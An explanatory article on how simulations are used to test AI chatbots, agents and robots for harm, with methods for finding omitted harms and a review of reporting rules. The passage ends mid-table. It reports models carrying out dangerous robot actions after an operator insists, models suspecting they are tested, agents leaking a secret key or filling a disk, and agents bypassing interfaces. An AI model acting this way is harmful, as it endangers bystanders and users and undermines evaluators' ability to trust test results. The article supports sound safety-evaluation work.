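Academic reports tend to disclose more. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis. It says the simulated users approximate clinical conditions but are not calibrated to real patients, and that the results can't show whether chatbots treat men and women differently. *SimAI* (2026), which also simulates psychiatric patients, says its "safety findings are conditional on its validity".

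In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote the scenarios and decided whether to vary how much a simulated teenager reveals, whether she accepts help, or how she reacts when the chatbot refuses something. Four clinicians also compared the realism of candidate simulators, using ten conversations. The sample is small, and clinicians' judgments of what sounds like a teenager are weaker evidence than a comparison with what teenagers write.

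Real conversations avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that we don't know how simulated mental health tests relate to real use, and examines 20,000 real conversations instead. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, a mental health AI company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though it may still be right.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another method, which replaces the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations with one from the new model and counts policy violations. OpenAI measured the method's error by applying it to an older model whose real rates it knew. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so if the true rate were 10 violations per 100,000 replies, a typical estimate would be about 8 or 12. Few reports on simulated users give such a figure. However, the users' messages are replayed,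 so users can't react to the new reply, and the method can't show a patient talking the model out of its advice. The sample also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data.

### The same hazard in chat and on a robot arm

The setting of a simulated user's request can matter as much as the user. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answer about a described situation is weak evidence of what it would do there, because a model acting in that situation gets messier information and has many more options.

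*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this for robots. Each of its eleven tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt posed each task in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated arm through camera images, one command at a time. The information that reveals the danger was available in every setting. Each of six models ran every task ten times per setting.

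| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The other three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. The chat test was therefore a fair guide to some models and a very poor one to others, and an evaluator could not have told which from the chat results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, looked as safe as the GPT models in the chat test. Models usually understood the danger, and in 73 per cent of unsafe runs they pointed it out before acting.

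Small choices in how to represent a scene also changed the results. In one task, the "mug" is a picture on a monitor, and a robot that tries to grasp it damages the screen. Models acted unsafely in 50 of 60 runs when a text log described the mug as "on the screen", and in 30 when they were given camera images. In a task about lighting a candle below a curtain, the text log stated the curtain's height and the images didn't. The text version was safer in that task, with 14 unsafe runs compared with 30 for the images.

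SayDo also simulates a user, an operator who follows a script. If the model refuses, the operator insists up to three times, without mentioning the danger or answering the model's objections. In 41 per cent of all unsafe runs, the model refused at first and then gave way to this insistence. In the settings where Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot step by step, it followed the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 runs and gave way to the operator in 54 more. Its unsafe rate in these settings is therefore about 25 per cent with an operator who insists, and would be about 1 per cent with one who accepts the first refusal. Workplaces have both kinds of people, so the evaluator has to decide which to simulate.

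Where the reasoning was visible, Alt found signs that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of runs that asked for a single answer or plan and 6 per cent of runs with step-by-step control. Early versions aroused more suspicion because they presented the danger at once, so Alt added one or two ordinary tasks before it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 per cent of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. That difference is far too small to explain a rise from 2 to 80 per cent, even if suspicion caused all of it. The GPT models' reasoning is rarely visible, so it is mostly unknown how often they suspected a test.

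The figures for single models are rough because they come from only eleven tasks and one simulated arm. The overall increase is more convincing, since it appeared in all eleven.

### Recording what happens besides the task

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests whether a model can do long jobs on a computer, such as filing an expense claim. Some jobs include a simulated user who knows a fixed set of facts and answers only when asked. In one such job, a visa application requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate shows $12,000. The model should ask for a new certificate instead of submitting the form.

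Candidate models for the benchmark's simulated user answered as the user at 20 prepared moments in each of 20 tasks, and people judged whether each answer was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 per cent and was chosen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.83 per cent, which isn't possible with 400 answers, so its score was presumably based on a different number. The check is useful because a simulated user that invents facts would spoil the test. It doesn't establish that real users would answer as promptly or accurately.

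For some tasks the benchmark also records side effects and reports them separately from the score. Eight checks look for damage such as leaked passwords, corrupted documents, a full disk, or changes that give someone excessive access to the computer. One model uploaded a project as instructed but published a secret key with it. Another saw that about 398 MB of disk space remained and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and the disk filled up.

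The builders also checked the records of two models for unsafe shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5, but it bypassed the visible interface in 45 of 108 tasks, compared with 27 for GPT-5.5. Newer models may behave differently. Which shortcuts should count is also debatable, since the total includes forcing a program to close, which many people do regularly.

The eight checks mostly protect the owner of the computer. None is designed to detect the model emailing a colleague's medical records to the wrong client. An evaluator who had started by listing that harm could add a ninth check that compares the recipients of every message with the people entitled to see its contents.

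## Checking a finished simulation for harms it cannot show

Once someone has thought of a harm, such as leaked medical records, anyone can add a test for it. But an evaluator who receives a finished simulation has to find the harms its builders did not think of. Six checks can help, and it makes sense to start with the one that depends least on her imagination.

### Trace real incidents backwards

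Suppose the delivery robots have worked in the town for a year, and the council has collected 40 incident reports from the company, the hospital and residents. For each report, the evaluator asks whether the simulator could have produced the event and whether the event would have affected the score. She goes through the four conditions for revealing a harm in order and files the report under the first one that is not met.

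| First condition that fails | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation contains nobody like the person harmed | 11 | A robot on the ramp keeps a wheelchair user in the road |
| The causal path doesn't exist | 9 | A robot skids on ice, but the simulated pavement is always dry |
| The simulator doesn't record the outcome | 8 | Queuing robots hold up walkers for several minutes |
| There are too few runs | 3 | Two robots meet in a narrow gap and one reverses into a walker |
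| None | 9 | A robot bumps into a walker on a busy afternoon |

The score could have registered 9 of the 40 incidents, and running the same simulation for longer would add only 3.

Filing each incident under a single condition can make the repair look easier than it is. Suppose 7 of the 11 incidents in the top row also involve an outcome the simulator doesn't record, such as a blocked ramp, and there are no other overlaps. Adding only the missing people would reveal 4 incidents, and adding only the missing records would reveal 8. Doing both would reveal 19, because the other 7 need both repairs, so she should note every condition that an incident fails.

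The same exercise works on real simulators. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, lists factors besides care homes that CovidSim left out in March 2020, including race, income and essential workers. CovidSim counts deaths, but its restrictions reduce everyone's contacts alike, apart from a measure aimed at older people. It therefore could not have shown that bus drivers who kept working through lockdown ran a higher risk of dying of COVID-19 than people who worked from home.

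At half an hour per report, sorting 40 reports takes 20 hours. Having a second person sort them independently doubles the time, but the disagreements between the two show where the sorting is a matter of opinion. The main weakness of this method is that many harms are never reported. A woman who avoids the high street because the robots frighten her probably won't file a report, so 9 out of 40 is not an estimate of the share of all harm that the simulation can show. A system that hasn't launched has no incidents to report, but its evaluator can use reports about similar products.

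### Swap a component

Next, the evaluator replaces one part of the simulation, runs the test again and sees whether the verdict changes. The most useful parts to replace are those that stand in for people, such as the pedestrian model, the simulated user or the reference driver. A change in the score matters less than a change in the verdict. Seshadri and colleagues' assistant completed between 67.0 and 75.9 per cent of its tasks, depending on which model played the customer. If the pass mark were 70 per cent, the choice of customer model would decide whether the assistant passed, but at 50 per cent it would pass with any of them.

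If the verdict changes, the evaluator knows that it depends on the swapped part. To tell which version is right, she still needs data on real people or a clearer statement of whom the system has to be safe for.

An unchanged verdict is reassuring only if the versions differ in a way that bears on the harm. Philosophers of science have debated this problem in work on *robustness analysis*, the search for results that hold across models with different assumptions. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) defends the method against Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, who object that models are rarely independent in the way it requires. Their objection matters here because three pedestrian models built from recordings of people on foot may give the same results and still give the council no information about ramps.

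Swapping parts is easy if the simulator accepts ready-made ones, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With three pedestrian models, two reference drivers and two traffic patterns, changing one part at a time takes five versions of the test, while trying every combination takes twelve. The shorter method can miss a harm that occurs only when two parts change together. For example, a wheelchair user may get stranded only if the robots wait a long time and the traffic is heavy.

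### Vary the structure as well as the settings

*Sensitivity analysis* varies a model's inputs within plausible ranges to find which most affect the result. Most such studies vary *parameters*, which are numbers such as walking speed. A model's *structure* is the people, places and processes it contains and the connections between them.

Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) report an unusually thorough parameter study in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*. CovidSim had 940 inputs, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from the team that built it, they tested 60 and kept 19 that affected its predictions. They gave each a range, such as three to six days between infection and becoming infectious, and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

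Testing just three values of each input in every combination would take 3¹⁹ runs, about 1.2 billion. Edeling and colleagues used a method that adds runs mainly for inputs that affect the output, so they needed only 3,000 for each of two scenarios. In both, the simulated government turned school closures and social distancing on and off as intensive-care cases rose and fell.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
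|---|---|---|
| Basic reproduction number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that turn restrictions on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification | 3.13 | 1.99 |

Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and amplification is the relative spread of the output divided by that of the inputs. In the stricter scenario, the relative spread of predicted deaths was therefore roughly three times that of the inputs. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for that scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice as many, with a small chance of five or six times as many.

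Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: how well social distancing worked, how soon people with symptoms isolated, and how long infected people took to become infectious. This ranking depends partly on how widely Edeling and colleagues varied each input. The delay before isolation was one day by default, but they let it vary from half a day to three and a half days, and a narrower range would have made the delay look less important.

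Neither scenario's range captured the UK's actual deaths well, and the stricter scenario clearly predicted too few. Report 9 did not claim that it would match them. Edeling and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may have been low partly because CovidSim did not explicitly model the spread of the virus in hospitals and care homes. (The study presumably used a version from before Ferguson's team added care homes.) They could not test this explanation because they varied only the program's settings and were "not in a position to change" its structure.

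Ordinary sensitivity analysis can't reveal an omission because it divides up only the variation that the program can produce. The share due to input *i* alone is

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / V

where *V* is the variance of the output and *Vᵢ* is the part that comes from that input. Together with the shares for combinations of inputs, these add up to 100 per cent whether or not the model leaves something out. In the robot simulation, an evaluator could vary walking speed, crowding and waiting times over 3,000 runs, and the number of stranded wheelchair users would be zero in every one.

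Narrow confidence intervals and a good fit to data do little to reveal harms that a simulation cannot show. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024) explains that a confidence interval holds only given the chosen model. A simple model often has a narrower interval than a complicated one because the same data can give more precise estimates of a few parameters than of many. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) reports several scenarios that all produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but differed greatly in how many people had been infected or were immune.

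To test structure, the evaluator can add a switch for each suspected omission, such as one that puts wheelchair users on the street and another that lets robots stop on ramps. She then varies the switches and the parameters together. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends doing this for everything uncertain in a model. Varying inputs together matters more as their number grows. If ten inputs each range from −1 to 1, changing one at a time from the centre reaches only points inside a ball that fills 0.25 per cent of the space of possible combinations.

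She should also vary the inputs of whatever she compares the system with. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how Cornell University modellers ran 2,000 combinations of settings for teaching on campus and analysed four more parameters for teaching online.

This check usually takes the most work, since somebody has to write code for each missing piece, and it requires access to the program. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a news item from the Dutch institute where Edeling works, quotes the researchers as saying that their study was possible only because Ferguson's team had published its code. Even with a large budget, the check can't cover omissions that nobody has noticed.

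### Find how large the omission would have to be

Threshold analysis, which showed when policy B became deadlier than policy A in the care home example, is also useful when an evaluator knows what the simulation leaves out but can't model it.

Suppose the simulation predicts 4 injuries per 100,000 robot deliveries, while the vans that the robots would replace cause 10. It leaves out injuries to wheelchair users whom robots strand in the road. If robots strand somebody *n* times per 100,000 deliveries, and each stranding has a chance *p* of ending in injury, the robots lose their lead when

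n × p > 10 − 4 = 6

| Strandings per 100,000 deliveries | Chance of injury above which vans are safer |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12% |
| 200 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |

If a few days of watching the ramps suggest about 200 strandings, the council only has to judge whether more than 3 in 100 end in injury. It may be able to rule that out without knowing the exact rate.

The threshold depends on what the council counts. If being stranded is itself a harm, 200 strandings outweigh the six injuries avoided unless one injury is more than about 33 times as bad as a stranding. If the council insists that wheelchair users be no worse off than they are with vans, the threshold is much lower. If, for example, 2 per cent of the people injured by vans use wheelchairs, vans injure 0.2 wheelchair users per 100,000 deliveries. With 200 strandings, the robots would be worse for this group if more than one stranding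 in a thousand ended in injury.

The lead of 6 is uncertain too. Edeling and colleagues similarly note that a single prediction of demand for hospital beds may fall safely below capacity even though the model gives a considerable chance that demand will exceed it. If plausible settings put the robots' lead between 2 and 9, a cautious evaluator would use 2, and the threshold for 200 strandings would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent.

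The calculation takes about an hour and requires no new runs. However, it works only for omissions that somebody has named, and several small ones can add up. Three omitted harms that each reach half the threshold would together reverse the conclusion, although none would alone.

### Audit the assumptions and interests

A simulation can pass all these checks even if it was built to answer the wrong question. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out *sensitivity auditing*, which extends sensitivity analysis of mathematical models to the whole modelling process. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) lists motivation, power relations, hidden assumptions and normative frameworks among the things an auditor should examine.

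*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as a checklist of seven rules. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the robots.

| Rule | Question about the robot test |
|---|---|
| Check for a rhetorical use of mathematics | Does "0.2 collisions per thousand kilometres" suggest more knowledge than the engineers have? |
| Hunt for assumptions | Who decided that every pedestrian can step up a kerb? |
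| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did anyone understate or exaggerate the uncertainty? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | Would longer waits at crossings change the verdict? |
| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders read and run the code? |
| Do the right sums | Who could lose from the robots, and does the test measure their losses? |
| Do a thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Did the team vary everything uncertain together? |

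Lo Piano and colleagues apply the rules to PISA, the test of 15-year-olds that the OECD uses to rank school systems. PISA is a survey rather than a simulator, but its rankings also depend on whom it includes. Countries may exclude pupils with special educational needs and newly arrived immigrants, and some have excluded more than the 5 per cent that the test's designers allow. The published margin of error does not account for these exclusions or for weaker pupils' tendency to skip the test.

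Araujo, Saltelli and Schnepf, in *Do PISA data justify PISA-based education policy?*, report that the second problem inflated England's score in 2000 and 2003 by two to three times the published standard error. Correcting for it would have moved England down three places in mathematics and two in science in the 2003 tables. The OECD also keeps some questions secret so that it can reuse them, which prevents outsiders from recalculating the rankings.

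Lo Piano and colleagues apply the rule about doing the right sums when they object that PISA treats education as a means to economic growth. Unlike the error in England's score, this is a dispute about what schools are for, and an auditor can't settle it with better statistics. But she can make sure readers know that PISA relies on a disputed view of education.

Someone who questions a model's purpose may criticize the model for failing at something it was never meant to do. This charge came up in a dispute over the Ecological Footprint, which compares the productive land and water that people's consumption requires with the amount available. Giampietro and Saltelli (2014), in *Footprints to nowhere*, doubted that a single number could capture something as complex as sustainability. Goldfinger and colleagues (2014), in *Footprint facts and fallacies*, replied that the Footprint was never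 meant to measure sustainability as a whole, and that the critics had judged it against a different question from the one it was designed for. An auditor of the robot test can avoid this mistake by first writing down what the engineers claimed in their report. They called the robots safe, so it is fair to criticize the missing ramps.

There are other reasons for caution. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* concedes that not every rule applies to every model. *Andrea Saltelli and Monica Di Fiore, eds., The Politics of Modelling* (Ronca, 2025), a review of the book that contains the checklist, complains that few chapters examine how people used a model in a particular setting. Saltelli also co-wrote both accounts of PISA, so they are not independent tests of his method. The rules cover where auditors should look but not how to weigh what they find, so two careful auditors could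 reach different verdicts.

Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to language models. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests whether a model works reliably for a stated use, such as screening job applicants, by altering its internal signals. This method examines the system under test, so an evaluator would still have to audit the simulator separately.

### Ask the people who could get hurt

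Lo Piano and colleagues argue that lay people affected by a decision should take part in judging the model behind it. For a street simulation, this could mean paying wheelchair users, blind people and parents to review some runs, then asking what happened to them in the past month that the simulation could not produce. They don't need to read code to answer. The Pittsburgh student whom a robot stranded, for example, could have pointed out that the simulation left out that outcome.

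The argument is plausible, but Lo Piano and colleagues do not measure how many omissions such people find that experts miss. An evaluator could measure this by having the two groups list missing harms separately. If the engineers name 12, a panel of residents names 15, and 6 appear on both lists, the panel has found 9 harms that the engineers missed.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many harms both groups missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. The residents found 6 of the engineers' 12 harms, or half. If the 15 harms on the residents' list are also half of all the missing harms, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 21 different harms, so about 9 remain. The true number is probably higher, because obvious harms tend to appear on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

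A panel costs money and takes a few weeks to organize. It will miss the experiences of people who don't attend, and harms that victims can't see. For example, if a program unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that it treated other people better.

### When to stop, and what to do about a failure

No number of checks can prove that nothing is missing, so the evaluator should write down a stopping rule before she starts. She might stop when neither a new batch of incidents nor a new panel reveals a harm large enough to change the verdict. She can use threshold analysis to decide how large that is. If she has time for only two checks, incident tracing and the panel are probably the best choice, because they bring in facts from outside the simulation.

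When a check fails, extending the simulator is the best response if the missing piece is easy to add or the data needed to model it exist. Counting how long robots block ramps may take only a few lines of code if the simulated street has ramps. Adding wheelchair users takes more work and may require rough guesses at their speed and routes.

Some harms are easier to test outside the simulator. The company could build a kerb and a ramp in a closed car park, send real robots to wait there, and ask wheelchair users to try to get past. Nobody would have to stand in traffic. The engineers would learn whether the robots move out of the way, but not how often this happens on a busy street.

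If neither is possible, the evaluator has to narrow the claim. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* states, for example, that its single model could not capture uncertainty about structure and that readers should treat its numbers as indicative guides. The robot company could likewise claim a low collision rate "with adult walkers on dry pavements". The council would then need other evidence about wheelchair users before allowing the robots on every pavement in town.

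## What current reporting rules require about simulations

The council can act on a narrow claim only if the company's report makes clear how narrow it is, and companies often disclose little more than a rule obliges them to. A reader can put the same six questions to any such rule. Does it require the report to

1. name the simulated agents,
2. describe the population,
3. list the outcomes that the simulator records,
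4. explain how the evaluators add those outcomes up,
5. state what the simulation leaves out, and why, and
6. say who made these choices?

### The UN regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement based on official approval of each type of vehicle. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement should start putting some or all of that text into national law, or explain in writing why it can't.

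No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

The manufacturer has to present a *safety case*, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), from the vehicle-rules tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch than on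 strict test methods and pass marks. The safety case therefore depends a good deal on what the manufacturer chose to simulate.

Virtual test tools must meet what UN News calls "strict credibility criteria". These developed from earlier UN guidelines, which a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) turned into draft provisions. The guidelines divide credibility into five properties: what the tool can do, how closely it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it is fit for its purpose. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), the guidelines also recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared.

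Suppose a manufacturer makes such a comparison by driving a real car at a dummy on a test track. The real car stops 1.2 metres short, and the simulated car stops 1.3 metres short of a simulated dummy. This close agreement is evidence that the simulator models the brakes and tyres accurately, but the results would agree just as well if the simulator's streets contained no wheelchair users. Checking the fifth property, fitness for purpose, could reveal that omission, but only if the written purpose mentioned wheelchair users.

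The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry lobby, reviewed the draft global regulation section by section. It called the provisions on simulation "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation tools. It also complained that the provisions were too vague because they don't define when validation is "sufficient". Carmakers have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the two complaints are compatible, since a rule can be precise about staff and paperwork and still leave open what the simulation should contain.

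### Whether manufacturers must justify their choice of road users

The nearest thing to an answer is in a guidance document meant to explain both regulations. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes proposals for it from April 2026, three of which bear on the question:

- On representativeness, tests should capture "a sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviours and characteristics" among other road users, as far as these are relevant to the conditions the vehicle is designed for.
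- On coverage, an assessor can look at the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. A footnote concedes that no single one of these is enough.
- On tests of what the car does when it can't carry on driving normally, the manufacturer is "encouraged" to describe the reasoning behind its choice of scenarios.

Using a wheelchair is a characteristic, so an assessor could cite the first proposal when asking why a simulation has no wheelchair users. That is more than most rules offer. But the manufacturer is the first to judge what is "sufficiently broad", and "encouraged" is a weak word. The guidance also introduces no new obligations and, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), may not be adopted before March 2027.

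Even a clear requirement may go unchecked, because some requirements in No. 185 have no provision for assessing them. Some assessment provisions also lack a matching requirement. In September 2026 the United Kingdom circulated a paper on these mismatches, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarizes.

The rules also cover outcomes other than collisions. One paragraph forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, which under the draft guidance doesn't include waiting to turn or slowing for a light. A robotaxi that habitually blocked wheelchair users by stopping on dropped kerbs might fall under this paragraph, depending on whether the assessor counted them as traffic.

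The text mostly lets the manufacturer decide how to add up outcomes. The car must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", the phrase behind Waymo's newest reference model. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the text doesn't define that driver or say how to demonstrate equivalence, and would rather rely on the absence of "unreasonable risk" in the meantime. That standard is no easier to measure, and it makes the comparison between one person's risk and another's at least as hard to see.

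Monitoring after launch could make up for some of a simulator's omissions, since real streets include the people it leaves out. But which incidents get reported depends on the reporting thresholds. The lobby discusses two of these, an injury that needs medical attention and damage that needs a tow truck. It thinks the first is too broad because it could cover somebody who buys a plaster at a pharmacy. Yet neither would cover a woman left waiting among moving cars for four minutes, frightened but unhurt.

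An assessor can also run her own tests. Under the draft guidance, these may be virtual, within the simulator's capabilities, and may go beyond the conditions the vehicle is designed for. She could therefore ask for a scenario the manufacturer left out, although each country decides whether to use this power. A town council has no such power, and the industry's worries about confidential information suggest that the council may not see much of the safety case either.

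The European Union already has its own law for fully automated vehicles in force, Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March. Regulation 2022/1426 goes further than the guidance above in two ways. It sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers must consider, so regulators make part of the selection. It also requires manufacturers to justify the modelling assumptions behind their virtual tools and explain how those assumptions limit the tools.

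Sometimes a reporting rule itself contains a simplification. Euro NCAP (2025), the European programme that gives new cars safety star ratings, lets manufacturers submit simulated results after a check of the simulation model. Its protocol defines "perfect perception", in which the car's system assigns every object a 100 per cent probability of existing. This is a sensible way to test braking and steering separately from vision, but it can't show a weakness in detecting wheelchair users like the one Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues found. Euro NCAP also requires physical tests, which could show such a weakness if one of the dummies sat in a wheelchair.

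### Standards from modelling

Ecologists and social scientists have a standard for describing what is in a model, the ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") protocol. Volker Grimm and colleagues published it in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and 2020. It is voluntary and widely used for *agent-based models*, in which many simulated individuals act and affect one another. It is unrelated to the "operational design domain" in car engineering, also abbreviated ODD, which means the conditions a vehicle is designed for.

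The 2020 version has seven parts. For the robot test, they would look something like this:

| Part of ODD | What the engineers would write |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To estimate collisions between robots and walkers; the model should reproduce observed walking speeds |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Robots and adult pedestrians, each with a position and speed; one high street |
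| Process overview and scheduling | Everyone moves ten times a second, robots first |
| Design concepts | Pedestrians avoid one another; the program records collisions |
| Initialization | 500 adults at random positions |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | The equations for walking and for stopping at a kerb |

A reader learns from the second row that the street contains only adults who walk. Nothing in the row shows that the engineers considered anyone else. In the 2020 revision, Grimm and colleagues acknowledged that the protocol had lacked a place to record the reasons for a model's design and how its builders judged whether it was fit for its purpose, and they added places for both.

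TRACE, which many of the same modellers developed, documents every stage of a model that will inform a decision. Its 2014 version has eight elements, from problem formulation to the comparison of results with new data. The first element must describe the decision the model will support, the people the model is for, the exact question, the outputs needed to answer it, and the range of cases where the model applies. The fourth must state and justify the model's simplifying assumptions.

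If the robot engineers had filled in the first element of TRACE honestly, they would probably have seen that a collision count could not settle whether to let robots onto the pavements. TRACE still depends on whom the modellers consult. It requires them to name the model's clients, but the client here is the council or the company, and the woman on the ramp is a third party.

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which earlier engineers had calibrated on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. NASA first issued the standard in 2008. The current revision, 7009B, dates from 2024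 and is binding on the NASA projects that adopt it.

Under the standard, builders must document and explain their assumptions and abstractions, and state the limits within which the model works. Anyone who reports results to a decision-maker must warn them if the model was used outside those limits. This would be a strong rule for the robots. If the engineers had written "adult walkers only" as a limit, using the result to approve robots for a whole town would require a warning on the page the council reads.

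A rule that requires builders to document their assumptions reveals a limit only if they have noticed it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches, including NASA's 7009B and the EU regulation. It counts NASA's among the most scientifically grounded but finds all five "largely declarative". Builders report on their own models, and outsiders have few ways to check the claims, which is a particular weakness when the model comes from another company. Crater's engineers could have measured how far the foam was outside the model's range, but when the builders of a simulated street never thought of a certain kind of person, nobody can measure how far that person is outside the simulation's range.

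### Rules for general AI systems

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each. For every relevant evaluation, the report must describe the tasks, the scoring, how testers drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how people perform on the same tasks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs.

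The samples are a clever idea because they let an official see how a simulated user writes without relying on the developer's description. But five samples can easily miss a group. If a tenth of the simulated users are over 55, the chance that none of them appears in the samples is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. An official who saw no one over 55 in the samples couldn't tell whether the simulation left that group out or the draw happened to miss it.

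The code also selects which risks developers must assess. Four are always required: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, but only "systemic" ones, meaning roughly those that could do damage on a large scale. A chatbot serving speakers of one dialect worse than others would probably not count as a systemic risk. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

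The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and less detailed than any of the vehicle rules. But it comes closer than most of them to addressing the problem of the ramps, because it recommends that organizations document the risks they will not, or cannot, measure. It also recommends that they record how far their results apply beyond the test conditions and consult affected communities "as necessary", so each organization decides when to consult them.

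Under the framework, evaluations that involve human subjects should be representative of the relevant population. An evaluation that replaces volunteers with simulated users has no human subjects, so this provision does not apply to it, even though using simulated users makes representativeness harder to achieve.

Researchers have also proposed reporting standards. In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for evaluations of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It begins with *threat relevance*, which means that before giving any score, the report should explain what ability the test measures and how that ability could lead to harm. This is the same order as listing the harms first. STREAM then covers how testers built and scored the test, drew out the model's abilities, compared its performance with people's and interpreted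 the result. It was not written for simulated populations and doesn't need to be, since most of the tests it covers are sets of questions.

In the table below, "partly" means the rule calls for information that might let a careful reader work out the answer, and "open" means the rule leaves the matter to the report's writer. Some of these marks are debatable.

| Rule | Agents | Population | Outcomes | Adding up | Omissions and reasons | Who decided |
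|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulations, with draft guidance | Partly | Partly | Yes | Open | Partly | Partly |
| ODD (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Open |
| TRACE (2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| NASA-STD-7009B (2024) | Partly | Open | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Partly | Open | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | Partly | Open | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
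| STREAM (2025) | Open | Open | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The last column is the weakest. Several rules identify people in some role, such as the simulation staff whose qualifications a carmaker must document, or the clients of a TRACE model. But a reader who learns that the person who ran the simulator has a doctorate in vehicle dynamics still doesn't know who decided to leave wheelchair users out of the simulated streets, or whether anyone made that decision at all.

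### Two reports measured against the six questions

The same questions apply to the simulation-based evaluations that companies already publish. Waymo's study of reconstructed fatal crashes, by Scanlon and colleagues, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra fare rather differently on them.

| Question | Scanlon and colleagues (driving) | GPT-6 Astra System Card (mental health tests) |
|---|---|---|
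| Simulated agents | Yes: the attentive reference driver, and the other parties to each crash | Partly: "realistic, yet adversarial" users, played by an unnamed model |
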